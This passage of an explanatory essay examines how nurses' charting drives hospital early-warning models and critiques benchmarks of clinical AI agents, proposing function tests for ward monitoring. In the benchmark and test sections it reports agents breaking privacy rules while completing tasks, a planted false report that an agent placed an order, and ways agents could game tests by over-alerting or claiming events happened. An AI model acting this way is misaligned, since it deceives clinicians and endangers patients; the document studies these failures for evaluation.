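The alerts are exactly as accurate as before, and the manager may welcome having fewer of them, but twice as many deteriorating patients get no warning. If the hospital lowers the threshold to restore the usual number of yellow icons, it will have to choose the additional patients using weaker information.

A NEWS score would still mean the same thing, but it would be based on older readings. A sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders would react later if nurses phoned later and doctors ordered cultures only after those calls.

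Rossetti describes one safeguard in CONCERN, an automatic check that compares the amount of data for each input with past amounts and emails the team if something is wrong. It might well detect a sudden halving of the entries, but a slow decline over two years would be harder to spot. The check also doesn't recover the missing readings.

Some evidence suggests the damage could be smaller than this. In Portsmouth, extra RN hours barely reduced missed checks on the sickest patients, so scheduled readings may not depend much on staffing. Those checks were required, however, and nobody has measured how optional ones change with staffing. Rossetti and colleagues point out that CONCERN improved outcomes during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of nurses. But both groups in the trial faced the same shortages, and the published results don't compare well-staffed days with badly staffed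 ones.

### What automatic charting does to the signal

A hospital can lose the same signals without cutting any nurses if it automates charting. Hospitals have good reasons to do so, because one study on Columbia's list found that nurses entered a piece of data about once a minute, or hundreds per shift. If monitors file vital signs automatically every 15 minutes, the readings will be more complete and probably more accurate. But every patient will have four readings an hour, so the number of readings will no longer distinguish the patient who worries the nurse.

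Breathing rate is the best example. Rossetti and colleagues explain that it was the only vital sign nurses still measured by hand in patients who weren't on a ventilator, and that how often they charted it was a consistently strong predictor. A chest patch would improve the measurement but remove that predictor, because nurses would no longer decide when to take it.

Software that drafts nurses' notes could have a similar effect. If it writes a note for every bedside visit, the existence of a note is no longer informative. It may also replace a remark such as "just doesn't look right" with a standard phrase, or omit it. But a system that records what nurses say aloud could capture worries they never had time to type.

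CONCERN's developers expected some of this. In 2021 they predicted that nurses would enter fewer readings by hand but add more comments to the automatic ones, and said they would adapt the model. This is plausible, since nurses who no longer type numbers have more time to explain them, but it remains a prediction. Columbia's list of CONCERN research, which runs into 2026, includes no comparison of the model's accuracy before and after a hospital automated its charting. The closest study is a 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues that combines charting patterns with the clinical values themselves, so the model could still use those values if the patterns became less informative.

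Nurses may also change their charting because of the software. A nurse who wants a doctor's attention could add readings until the icon turns yellow, or a nurse who trusts the green icon could check the patient less. The team planned to update the model every three months in case charting habits shifted, but after an interim analysis at the first site, they decided no update was needed and kept one version throughout.

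### Could sensors and retraining replace the lost data?

The best reply to the thought experiment is that a sensible hospital would replace the old model. It would fit continuous sensors, collect data from the new ward and train a new model on that data. A patch that counts breaths every minute gives 1,440 readings a day, compared with four from a nurse who comes every six hours. With that much detail, software may detect the illness directly, without having to infer it from a nurse's worry.

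Epic's second version makes it more credible that a model that depends on clinicians' behavior today need not always do so. Its developers changed the type of model, each hospital tuned it on its own patients, and it outperformed the first version at every site.

But retraining also requires a record of which patients deteriorated, and that record can be incomplete. Deaths are easy to count but rare, so CONCERN's developers also used sepsis, arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care, some of which are recorded only if staff recognize them. If a ward with three nurses overlooks a mild case of sepsis and the patient recovers, the new training data will list him as healthy, and the model will learn not to flag similar patients.

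Warnings can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics, on average, 7 hours before the patient met the definition that many models learn to predict. Taking readings more often won't fix this if the models are still trained to predict the same definition.

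Sensors also can't replace a nurse's hands-on examination. A hospital that wants to rely on sensors would do better to install them and train the new model while all six nurses are still on the ward. Before cutting any nursing positions, it could then remove the nurses' entries from the data and see which patients the model misses.

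## What current evaluations of clinical AI agents measure

Few hospitals will run an experiment like that before buying a clinical AI agent. They are more likely to rely on evaluations that the developer or a research group has published. Most of these evaluations report task accuracy, which is how often a system gives the right output on a task it is given.

Researchers measure accuracy by collecting tasks, deciding on the right answer to each, and counting the share the system gets right. *NurseLLM* (2025) tests a language model trained for nursing on questions in the style of the NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses. Such a question might describe a man who is breathing fast and has a hard belly, then ask what the nurse should do first. The question gives the system findings that a nurse would have to get by noticing the problem and examining him.

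Task accuracy also counts every task equally, however much depends on it. Suppose two agents each phone 100,000 patients, and one call in 1,000 carries a sign of deterioration:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of deterioration caught | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Harmless mistakes on other calls | 0 | 100 |
| Calls handled correctly | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Task accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |

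Agent A misses every patient who is getting worse and still scores 99.9%. The two agents differ in sensitivity, the share of patients with a problem whom the system flags, which is 0% for A and 100% for B.

### Hippocratic AI: nurses who pretend to be patients

Hippocratic AI, the company behind Nurse Co-Pilot, tested its phone agents in 307,038 calls, which its chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), describes in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. In these calls, 6,234 licensed clinicians, nearly all nurses, posed as patients and flagged anything that seemed wrong. Nurses at the company reviewed the flags, and physicians settled the difficult cases. The reviewers also graded wrong advice by how much harm it could do.

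The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in an early version of the company's system to 99.38% in Polaris 3.0. Advice that could cause minor harm fell to 0.07%, and the reviewers found none that could cause severe harm.

*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on Polaris 4, reports a safety score of 99.9% on real calls with patients. The same table gives human clinicians 81.16%, which would mean that they give wrong advice almost one time in five. The paper's safety section calls the tasks equivalent but doesn't describe which clinicians the company tested or how. The company's reported score for Polaris 1.0 also changed, from 96.79% in the 2025 account to 93.23% in the 2026 one.

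These evaluations test more than an exam does, because the test calls included emergencies that the agent had to pass to a person. A caller can mention chest pain while the agent is explaining how to prepare for a colonoscopy. More than thirty supporting models assist the main model, which talks to the caller, and some of them check whether the call needs escalation. The full system had an error rate of 0.07% on escalation decisions, compared with 7.4% for the main model alone and 15.0% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

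But the safety and escalation tables don't give the agent's sensitivity, and an escalation error rate of 0.07% could mean that it missed a much larger share of the patients who needed escalation. Polaris 4 escalated 0.77% of calls. If both percentages refer to all calls, the agent escalated 770 of every 100,000 calls and made about 70 escalation errors. In the worst case, all 70 were failures to escalate. Then, even if all 770 escalations were necessary, the agent missed 70 of the 840 patients who needed escalation, or one in 12. The company graded all the errors as harmless, so they probably don't include many obvious emergencies.

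The escalation rate had been 3.40% two months earlier, with Polaris 3. The company says its newer models ask better follow-up questions and so avoid unnecessary transfers. That would be a benefit, but finding out whether the drop was safe would require following up patients whom the old version would have escalated and the new one didn't.

The score covers only connected calls, so it also leaves out patients who never answered. At WellSpan Health, a Pennsylvania health system, the agent called 11,000 patients to give them normal mammogram results and reached 46% of them. Missing that call is no cause for concern, but a patient on a ward who doesn't answer may be too drowsy to pick up, and a nurse would go and check.

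### Sentinel: sorting readings from patients at home

Sentinel is an AI agent that judges how urgently a patient at home needs attention. The patient sends in a blood pressure, an oxygen level or a weight, and the agent searches the medical record for anything that bears on it. It then assigns one of four levels:

- Emergency: contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- Urgent: contact the patient within 24 hours.
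- Monitor: review within 14 days.
- Not an issue: do nothing.

Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested a clinical AI agent on 500 past readings from 340 patients of AnsibleHealth, the company that built it. Three clinicians graded each reading, drawn from a panel of three physicians and three nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe). The majority grade was treated as the correct answer. The team dropped 33 readings on which all three clinicians disagreed, leaving 467. The clinicians were unanimous on only 43% of the original 500, so the answer treated as correct was often decided by a two-to-one vote.

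| Measure | Sentinel's result |
|---|---|
| Emergencies it called emergencies | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Emergency or urgent readings it gave either label | 92 of 104 (88%) |
| Readings it rated too high (overtriage) | 105 of 467 (22.5%) |
| Readings it rated too low (undertriage) | 38 of 467 (8.1%) |

This report is much more informative than a single accuracy figure because it separates missed patients from false alarms. Sentinel labeled 56 readings as emergencies, more than twice as many as the clinicians did, which helps explain why it missed so few. It also left 12 patients who needed contact within a day waiting up to two weeks or with no follow-up.

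A simple alarm with fixed thresholds caught 102 of the 104 patients who needed contact within a day, more than Sentinel did, but it raised 148 false alarms compared with Sentinel's 52.

### Did Sentinel beat the clinicians?

Kim and colleagues report that Sentinel caught 97.5% of emergencies, while individual clinicians caught only 60%. They scored each clinician against the other two reviewers of the same reading and excluded readings on which those two disagreed. This method penalizes clinicians for disagreeing in one direction but not the other.

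Suppose two clinicians call a reading an emergency and the third calls it urgent. The third is scored as missing an emergency because the other two agree. The first two get no credit for catching it because, for each of them, the other two clinicians disagree, so the reading is not counted in their score.

The published counts imply that all three clinicians agreed on 8 of the 24 emergencies and two of the three agreed on the other 16. The calculation is then:

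- Each of the 8 unanimous emergencies counts as three catches, making 24.
- Each of the 16 split emergencies counts as one miss, making 16.
- The clinicians' sensitivity is 24 ÷ (24 + 16) = 60%.

If all their votes counted, the clinicians would have caught 56 of 72, or 78%. That figure is too high, because each clinician is then judged against a reference that their own vote helped set. Sentinel did better than either figure, but its lead is probably smaller than the headline gap.

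According to the abstract, Sentinel also outperformed every clinician at catching readings that needed contact within a day. But in the results table, one nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 (95%), compared with 91% for Sentinel. The same nurse practitioner recognized only one of eight emergencies and rated a third of all readings as too urgent.

The clinicians and the agent, Sentinel, did different tasks. The clinicians read a prepared summary with charts, diagnoses and notes, while Sentinel chose what to look up, using about ten searches per reading. The clinicians had unlimited time but typically took between 7 and 28 seconds, less than a careful nurse would spend on a patient who might be in danger. All six clinicians were also co-authors affiliated with the company.

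Still, the agent's thoroughness seems to matter. In one case, an 87-year-old woman sent in a weight of 72.05 kg, and most of the clinicians saw no issue. Sentinel found that she had left the hospital a day earlier and had gained about 5 kg in two days, a sign that she was retaining fluid. It rated the reading urgent. Two physicians who later reviewed the case agreed that she needed prompt attention, and one considered it an emergency.

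Those two physicians reviewed the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they decided that none was a clear case of overtriage. But they could read Sentinel's reasoning while they judged, which may have swayed them, and the review covered only cases that Sentinel had rated as more urgent than the clinicians had.

The study didn't test whether patients did better. Kim and colleagues cite TIM-HF2, a trial in which a center staffed by doctors day and night monitored heart failure patients at home, and deaths fell by 30%. Earlier trials of home monitoring had found no overall benefit. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the many alarms that nobody had sorted, a problem Sentinel could well fix. But the staff in TIM-HF2 could also change a patient's medicines, and this evaluation ends when the agent assigns a level.

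A patient who feels too ill to step on the scale sends nothing, and this test never asks the agent to notice that.

### CodeClinic: intensive care every four hours

Ossowski, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeClinic*, built a test that makes an agent follow the same patient over time. It uses the records of 2,000 past stays in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The agent reviews each patient on admission and every four hours until hour 48, which makes 13 checkpoints. At each one it works like this:

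1. The agent sees its own summaries of earlier checkpoints and can search the record up to that hour, but no further.
2. It lists the conditions it suspects and any that are serious enough for an alert.
3. It decides whether to escalate or continue monitoring, and sets a priority.
4. It writes a short summary for the next checkpoint.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose correctly between escalating and monitoring at 76.2% of checkpoints, but got all 13 checkpoints right in only 34.0% of stays. If its errors had been spread at random, the second figure would have been about 3% (0.762¹³), so the errors must have clustered in certain patients, as a nurse's errors may also do.

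The 76.2% score is less impressive than it looks, because "escalate" was the right answer at 20,114 of the 26,000 checkpoints. A program that always escalated would score about 77% without reading anything, but it would make a ward no safer than having no alarm. The comparison is approximate because Ossowski and colleagues ran the most advanced models on only about a fifth of the data.

The lists of conditions are harder to get right by guessing. Ossowski and colleagues scored them with F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the right conditions and adds few wrong ones. The best scores were 47 out of 100 for alerts and 44 for suspected conditions. Newer models will probably do better.

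The test's right answers come from fixed rules applied to the patient record. A lactate level above 4, for instance, triggers an alert. The test therefore never counts a patient as in danger while the recorded data look normal, which is when a nurse's worry is most valuable. Some of the rules also use treatments that staff had already started, such as mechanical ventilation. The first version of Epic's sepsis model also used treatments already under way.

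*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against doctors' judgment instead of rules. Senior physicians labeled 930 half-hour periods from the stays of 94 intensive care patients, using the full records and knowing how each case turned out. The agents saw only what had happened up to that point. The best system correctly identified whether a patient was improving, stable or deteriorating 45.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

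The agents tended to stick with their early impression of a patient even when later evidence contradicted it. One system found more than half of the treatments the physicians favored, but 47% of its recommendations matched actions they had marked as dangerous. The physicians also considered about 5% of the hospital staff's recorded treatment decisions potentially harmful.

Both tests usefully follow patients over many hours, but they prompt the agent when it is time to look. A nurse on a ward has to decide when to look while four other patients are waiting.

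### PatientAgentBench: booking the appointment and missing the symptom

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon, tested ten AI models in 1,200 text conversations each with simulated patients, played by another AI model. The agent could see the patient's record, book appointments, request refills and message a doctor. It didn't know why the patient had come, so it had to ask.

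Two AI models then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using criteria that clinicians had helped write. A score of 3 was a pass. One dimension was whether the agent completed the patient's request. Another was triage, meaning whether it asked about symptoms before acting and recommended the right level of care. Here are four of the ten models:

| Model | Passed on completing the request | Passed on triage |
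|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 32% |

These results are the clearest evidence that a model can complete tasks accurately and still monitor patients poorly. All four models nearly always did what the patient asked, but two failed on triage in about two-thirds of conversations. A common fault was carrying out an administrative request without checking whether the patient had a medical problem. The best models did this far less often, so the weakness isn't inherent to the technology.

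Escalation counts toward the triage and clinical safety scores rather than having its own. An agent that misses emergency symptoms automatically gets a 1 for clinical safety. Pass rates for safety ranged from 56% to 99%. The strongest agents also intercepted some dangerous requests. For example, GPT-5.5 declined a request for a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, for a patient with asthma.

Two scoring choices may have inflated the results. If a conversation gave the agent little chance to show a skill, the score for that skill defaulted to 4, which is a pass. The two models that did the scoring, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also among the ten tested and finished first and second. The scoring was blind, but a model may still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

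Vatanparvar and colleagues had eight clinicians score 75 of the conversations to check the AI scorers. The clinicians' scores were within one point of the AI scores in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the dimension. This is a loose standard, because a 2 and a 3 count as agreement even though one is a fail and the other a pass.

The patient speaks first in every conversation. An agent that does well on the test can recognize danger in what a patient tells it, but the test doesn't measure whether the agent would check on a patient who says nothing.

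### What the AI leaves out

When monitoring fails, the error is often an omission, which an evaluation can miss if it grades only the advice an AI gives. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) accounted for omissions by listing the possible actions in advance. It used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, so an AI system lost points both for recommending a harmful action and for leaving out a necessary one.

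The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A system that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Humans left things out too. In a randomized study of 101 physicians, those with AI help did better than those without it, but they often ignored good suggestions and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. However, each case started with a doctor who had already noticed a problem and written it down.

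*PhysicianBench* (2026) also draws on requests for specialist advice, but requires the agent to carry out the work in a record system. The best agents completed 46% of 100 long tasks. The benchmark leaves most inpatient work for future versions.

### An agent that has to call back

None of the tests so far requires an agent to keep trying until somebody acts. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) comes closest. It puts agents in the role of a patient advocate in 47 simulated cases based on real ones, such as getting a new walker for a patient with two insurance plans. A clinic may not answer the first call, so the agent has to try again or find another way to reach it. To pass, the agent must get the result without breaking any rules, such as the rule against sharing records without the patient's consent.

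Claude Opus 5 got the required result in 81.6% of its runs, but passed in only 52.5%. Across all 14 models, the models broke at least one rule in 28% of the runs where they got the required result.

Working out whom to contact, and in what order, was harder for the models than making the contact. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a sequence of contacts that worked, pass rates rose from 30% to 91% for one and from 44% to 97% for the other. This is encouraging because a hospital can supply that local knowledge. But a surgeon who thinks the call can wait until morning is a different obstacle from a clinic that doesn't answer the phone, and a leaking bowel is more dangerous than a walker that arrives late.

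### Which monitoring functions the evaluations cover

The table compares the evaluations with five things nurses do. "Partly" means the evaluation covers part of the function or an easier version of it.

No evaluation in the table lets an agent see or touch a patient, so credit for worry is based on what patients say or on facts in the record. Credit for interception is based on catching patients' mistakes and unsafe requests. None of the evaluations tests whether an agent objects when a doctor gives a dangerous order.

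| Evaluation | Noticing unprompted | Worry without abnormal numbers | Interception | Escalation until someone acts | Watching over many hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NurseLLM's exam questions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hippocratic AI's test and patient calls | Partly: symptoms that come up during another task | Partly: what the caller says | Partly: patients' medication mistakes | Partly: passes the call to a person | No: scores single calls |
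| Sentinel | Partly: danger in a reading it receives | Partly: ordinary readings with a worrying history | No | No: only assigns a level | No: judges each reading once |
| CodeClinic | Partly: chooses what to look up, but not when | No: fixed rules set the answers | No | No: only chooses "escalate" | Yes: 48 hours |
| RealICU | Partly: has to spot a change, but not choose when to look | Partly: physicians set the answers | No | No | Yes: repeated checks during a stay |
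| PatientAgentBench | Partly: symptoms behind a routine request | Partly: symptoms the patient describes | Partly: unsafe requests from patients | Partly: advises urgent care or messages a doctor | No: one conversation |
| NOHARM | Partly: penalizes missing actions, but a doctor asks first | No | No | No | No |
| BABA-Bench | No: starts with an assigned case | No | No | Yes, but for administrative problems | Partly: follows a case through delays |

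## How to test an AI for monitoring functions

Almost every evaluation in that table begins by showing the agent what to look at, such as a question, a new reading or a patient's message. A function test instead checks whether a system performs a monitoring function unprompted, under the conditions of real care. The tester gives the agent a ward to look after, arranges for something to go wrong, and checks whether the patient gets help in time.

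An agent that raises the alarm about every patient would pass a test made up only of emergencies, so the test must pair each patient in danger with a similar-looking patient who is fine. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used a similar pairing to test AI models that grade clinical agents. Ghafouri took correct runs of agents working in a record system, made 416 copies with one clinical error each, and measured how much more often a grader flagged the faulty copy than the original. Graders that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell the faulty copies from the originals. The benchmark's own grader, which uses fixed rules, passed all 38 runs in which the agent placed an order without first looking up a required laboratory result. Testers therefore have to grade what the agent did and when, as well as its final answer.

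The table lists seven function tests. "Proposal" means that the design is a suggestion and doesn't come from a published test.

| Function test | What it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A change nobody asks about | Surveillance | Published for a simulated emergency department; proposal for wards |
| A patient who looks ill with normal readings | Worry | Proposal |
| A planted wrong order | Interception | In yearly use for hospital ordering software; proposal for AI agents |
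| A doctor who doesn't answer | Escalation | Published for administrative problems; proposal for emergencies |
| Data that silently stop | Surveillance | Published for agents that search records; proposal for live monitoring |
| A long quiet stretch before a rare event | Surveillance | Published outside medicine; proposal for wards |
| A rerun without nurse-made data | Dependence on nurses | Published in part for a sepsis model; proposal for other systems |

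The time limits below are examples, and a hospital would have to set its own.

### A change nobody asks about

In one test, the agent is writing discharge instructions for four patients while the breathing rate of a fifth, who had bowel surgery, rises from 16 breaths a minute to 26. No alarm sounds and nobody mentions him. The agent passes if it finds the change and gets a nurse to his bedside within 30 minutes. In a matched control test, the patient breathes fast for a few minutes after walking to the bathroom and doesn't need a nurse.

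The easiest way to game this test is to send a nurse to every patient every half hour. A simulator can prevent that by making nurses scarce. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simulated hospital that tracks beds, staff workload and equipment, so every decision affects what the agent can do next.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, used this simulator to put agents in charge of an emergency department for a shift. Twelve patients arrived at different times, and the agent didn't know when each would get worse. An AI model graded the agents from 1 to 5. The best of the four standard agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.39 for diagnosis but only 3.34 for timeliness and 2.94 for carrying out critical actions. As the queue grew, it tended to attend to recent and easier cases while the sickest patients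 waited. A better operating manual, a treatment reference and three helper agents raised timeliness to 3.79 and critical actions to 3.67, so part of the weakness came from the setup rather than the model.

Monitoring a ward is harder in one respect than monitoring an emergency department, where every patient has come in with a problem. The agent's other work in the test should also be dull, because Vatanparvar and colleagues found that agents were most likely to ignore the rest of a patient's record during administrative tasks, where it seemed irrelevant.

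### A patient who looks ill with normal readings

In one test, an actor lies in a real ward bed and plays a man who is bleeding internally. Make-up turns his face gray, he picks at the sheets, and he answers in single words, while the test system sends normal vital signs to the monitor. The AI gets the same inputs it would have on that ward, which may be a camera, a microphone, a chest patch or only the patient's record. It passes if it asks someone to examine him within 30 minutes. In a matched comparison case, the patient has the same readings but is just tired.

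A developer could game this test by training the agent to recognize make-up and acting. Videos of real patients, recorded with their consent before they got worse, would be harder to game. The videos should include patients with a range of skin colors.

An agent without a camera will probably fail unless it talks to the man. The hospital needs to know that someone else still has to look at him, even if that seems unfair to the developer.

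A simulation would be cheaper. In *ClinEnv* (2026), an AI model plays the doctor in charge of a hospital stay and gets information only by asking four simulated sources: the patient, a nurse, the laboratory or the medical history. A tester could make every reading normal and have only the simulated nurse report, when asked, that the patient has turned gray. This would test whether the model asks the nurse, but it assumes that a nurse has already looked at the patient.

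### A planted wrong order

American hospitals already do this to their ordering software. The Leapfrog Group, which surveys hospitals on safety and publishes the results, includes a test in its yearly survey. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, explain how it works:

1. The hospital enters made-up patients, with diagnoses and test results, into its own record system.
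2. A clinician orders drugs for them. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died.
3. The clinician notes whether the system warns about each order or blocks it.
4. The clinician also enters harmless control orders. Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital that reports too many warnings on these.

The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, but in 2018 the software still caught only 33% of orders for drugs that conflicted with the patient's diagnosis. Adam Hart faced a similar conflict when the sepsis protocol called for fluids in a dialysis patient. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hospitals had 4 fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in score. This suggests that the test measures something that matters to patients, though it doesn't prove that the software prevented the injuries,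 because safer hospitals may also score better.

To test a clinical AI agent, the tester would hide wrong orders among hundreds of correct ones. Some should conflict with the record, such as a tenfold overdose. Others should conflict only with what someone at the bedside could find, such as morphine for a man whose bowel has stopped moving. The agent passes if it keeps the drug from reaching the patient and tells a doctor why. An agent could game the test by objecting to anything unusual, so some of the correct orders should look odd, such as a very high dose of morphine for a cancer patient who has taken it for months.

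Nurses don't always pass this test either. In 1966, researchers had a stranger who called himself a doctor phone 22 nurses at an American hospital. He told each to give twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually a sugar pill. An observer had to stop 21 of them from giving it. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. The setup matters a great deal, so an AI and the nurses it is compared with need the same orders under the same conditions.

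The wrong order can also come from another AI. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of AI agents that play medical specialists and agree on an answer to a medical question. In 29% of 14,400 cases, an automatic auditor found that the group had relied on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence. The true share may be lower, because medical experts reviewed a sample of 200 failures of all kinds that the auditor had flagged, and rejected 48 of them.

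A tester could send the monitoring agent each wrong order twice, once in a doctor's name and once in a sepsis agent's name, and see whether it objects equally often. Both agents should run on the models the hospital plans to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other's errors.

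### A doctor who does not answer

Now the agent knows that the man is ill, but the on-call doctor doesn't answer the phone, and a second doctor says she will see him in the morning. The rapid response team would come if the agent called it. The agent passes if someone who can treat the man reaches his bed within 30 minutes of the first call, and sending messages is not enough.

An agent could pass this test by calling the rapid response team for every patient. In the twin case, therefore, the doctor has a good reason to wait, having examined the patient an hour ago and already ordered a scan. The tester should also check the phone log rather than rely on the agent's notes. One of the errors Ghafouri planted was a false report that the agent had placed an order.

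BABA-Bench already tests this kind of persistence, but its patients don't get worse while the agent waits.

An AI could well beat nurses here, since staff in the PRONTO trial made the required call on only 27% of days.

### Data that silently stop

In one test case, a patient's chest patch comes loose at 1 a.m., and the screen keeps showing his last reading of 16 breaths a minute. The agent passes if it notices within 15 minutes that the reading is old and sends someone to check both the patient and the patch. A CONCERN icon that stays green because no nurse has had time to visit is a similar failure. An agent could game the test by reporting every brief gap, so a matching case has the patch off because the patient has gone for a scan, as his record shows. The agent should not report this gap.

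*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test. AI agents had to find information in patients' records and sometimes place an order while the system produced one of six kinds of fault, such as old or incomplete data or another patient's results. Depending on the model, agents failed in 32% to 68% of runs with a fault, on tasks the same model could do without one. The test used only small models that anyone can download, and the leading models may do better. Some faults produced an error message, so these figures don't measure silent failures alone.

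Zhan and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the agents how to recover from faults raised one model's success rate from 49% to 60% but didn't help two others. Software that checked the data automatically raised the success rates of all three, to between 72% and 92%. A hospital should therefore not expect to fix this problem by adding a line to the agent's instructions.

The automatic checks could also make an agent look safer while it completed fewer tasks. In one experiment, they reduced the number of runs that left a record in an unsafe state from 12 to 0, but successful runs fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. A tester who counted only unsafe changes would have called this an improvement. A function test therefore has to count it as a failure when the AI does nothing for a patient who needs help.

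### A long quiet stretch before a rare event

The agent monitors a ward through three weeks of nights replayed from real records. The nights are uneventful except for the twentieth, when one patient deteriorates. The agent passes if it detects the deterioration as reliably and as quickly as it would have in the first hour.

People who watch for a signal get worse at spotting it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) mentions this research but warns against assuming that anything similar happens inside a language model. But AI agents fail at waiting in other ways.

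*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Sentinel triage agent, tested this outside medicine. Agents watched simulated websites and had to react to an event, such as a share price reaching $500. An agent could game such a test by waiting until just before the end and then claiming the event had happened. So in 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out.

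With a simple timer to wait between checks, GPT-5.4 completed 68% of the tasks when they lasted up to 10 minutes and 56% when they lasted up to 40 minutes. When it failed at the longer length, it had usually given up too early. With a tool that woke it when the page changed, it completed 75% and 69%, respectively, and the typical task at the longer length cost about a tenth as much as with the timer. The way an agent waits evidently matters, but a 12-hour night shift is 18 times as long as the longest task.

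A ward test would also need far more cases without an event than SentinelBench has, because the Mayo Clinic's worry study had one event for every 184 patient-shifts.

### A rerun without nurse-made data

The tester runs the system on past patients twice, once with the full record and once without the extra readings, comments, notes and records of withheld drugs that exist because a nurse was concerned. Both runs include scheduled readings and sensor data. The system passes if it catches nearly as many deteriorating patients in the second run with the same number of alarms. A drop of more than 5 percentage points in the share of deteriorating patients caught might count as a failure.

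Kamran and colleagues did part of this for Epic's sepsis model by looking only at predictions made before clinicians had acted. A tester could do a version for agents in *ClinEnv* by switching off the simulated nurse and counting how many decisions get worse.

A developer could game the rerun on old patient records by removing the nurses' obvious entries but leaving later entries that resulted from them. For example, a blood culture ordered ten minutes after a nurse's phone call still reflects the nurse's suspicion. The tester, not the developer, should therefore choose what to remove. Even an honest rerun is incomplete, because nurses treated the patients in those records, and some of the patients would have got sicker without them.

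### Why the parts can pass while the ward fails

A hospital could run each of these tests on the AI alone and still miss a danger that comes from how its parts and the ward fit together. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, illustrate this with an AI agent that supports patients after an operation:

1. A patient reports a new symptom.
2. The agent looks up a kidney test that is 105 minutes old, although the hospital's limit for decisions about medicines is 60 minutes.
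3. It classifies the symptom as routine discomfort. If the patient had worded the message differently, it would have chosen another category.
4. It drafts advice on changing a medicine and doesn't alert the staff.
5. It records the problem as resolved.
6. It puts a follow-up task in the nurses' queue with low priority, and the task misses the shift handover.

The nurses who come on duty may not hear about a patient even if every component of the AI passes its own tests. This can happen when the record search returns correctly formatted data, the classifier meets its accuracy target and the message reads well.

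Mirto and colleagues invented this case, including the time limit, so it shows how such a failure could happen but not how often it does. They also reviewed 262 papers on testing AI agents and similar systems. Only 14 were mainly about whether a system's behavior stays valid as data age and conditions change.

Medi-Span, a product that warns doctors about dangerous drug orders, scored lower on average in hospitals than when tested on its own. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the product alone, with every alert switched on, scored 94% on the Leapfrog test. Hospitals that used it in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with scores ranging from 24% to 100%. For drugs that conflict with a diagnosis, the product scored 100% alone and 36% in the hospitals.

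Some of this gap is probably deliberate, because hospitals can switch off alerts that annoy their doctors. But patients are protected by their hospital's version of the system, not the manufacturer's, so Leapfrog tests each hospital's own version. It gives every hospital slightly different questions to prevent gaming.

If an AI agent is supposed to alert a nurse, its function test should take place on the hospital's own ward, with its phones and night staff, and some of the planted emergencies should begin just before a shift change. If five steps each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all five work only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

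### How many false alarms a ward can take

The twins in these tests show whether an agent raises false alarms, but real wards have far more patients like the healthy twins than emergencies. At the Mayo event rate, a ward with 30 patients and three shifts a day has an event about every two days. An AI that catches 90% of events and wrongly flags 5% of the other patient-shifts would raise about 4.5 false alarms a day, or ten for every real alarm. To get that ratio down to two, it could wrongly flag only about 1% of those patient-shifts.

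If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each alarm, 4.5 false alarms a day take 45 minutes across the whole ward. The ward can probably spare that time. The greater danger is that nurses may learn that ten out of eleven alarms are false and stop hurrying to check them. In the Mayo study, reviewers confirmed 77% of the possible deteriorations that nurses flagged, which is a high standard for an AI to meet.

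Kim and colleagues argue that an agent should err toward too many alerts, because a missed emergency can't be undone, but only as long as staff can handle the volume. Before the test, the hospital should set a limit on alert volume and the sensitivity it requires. If it plans to cut nurses, it should base the limit on what the remaining staff can handle.

### Choosing the comparator

Whether an AI's result is good enough depends on what the AI would replace:

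| The hospital's plan | Fair comparator |
|---|---|
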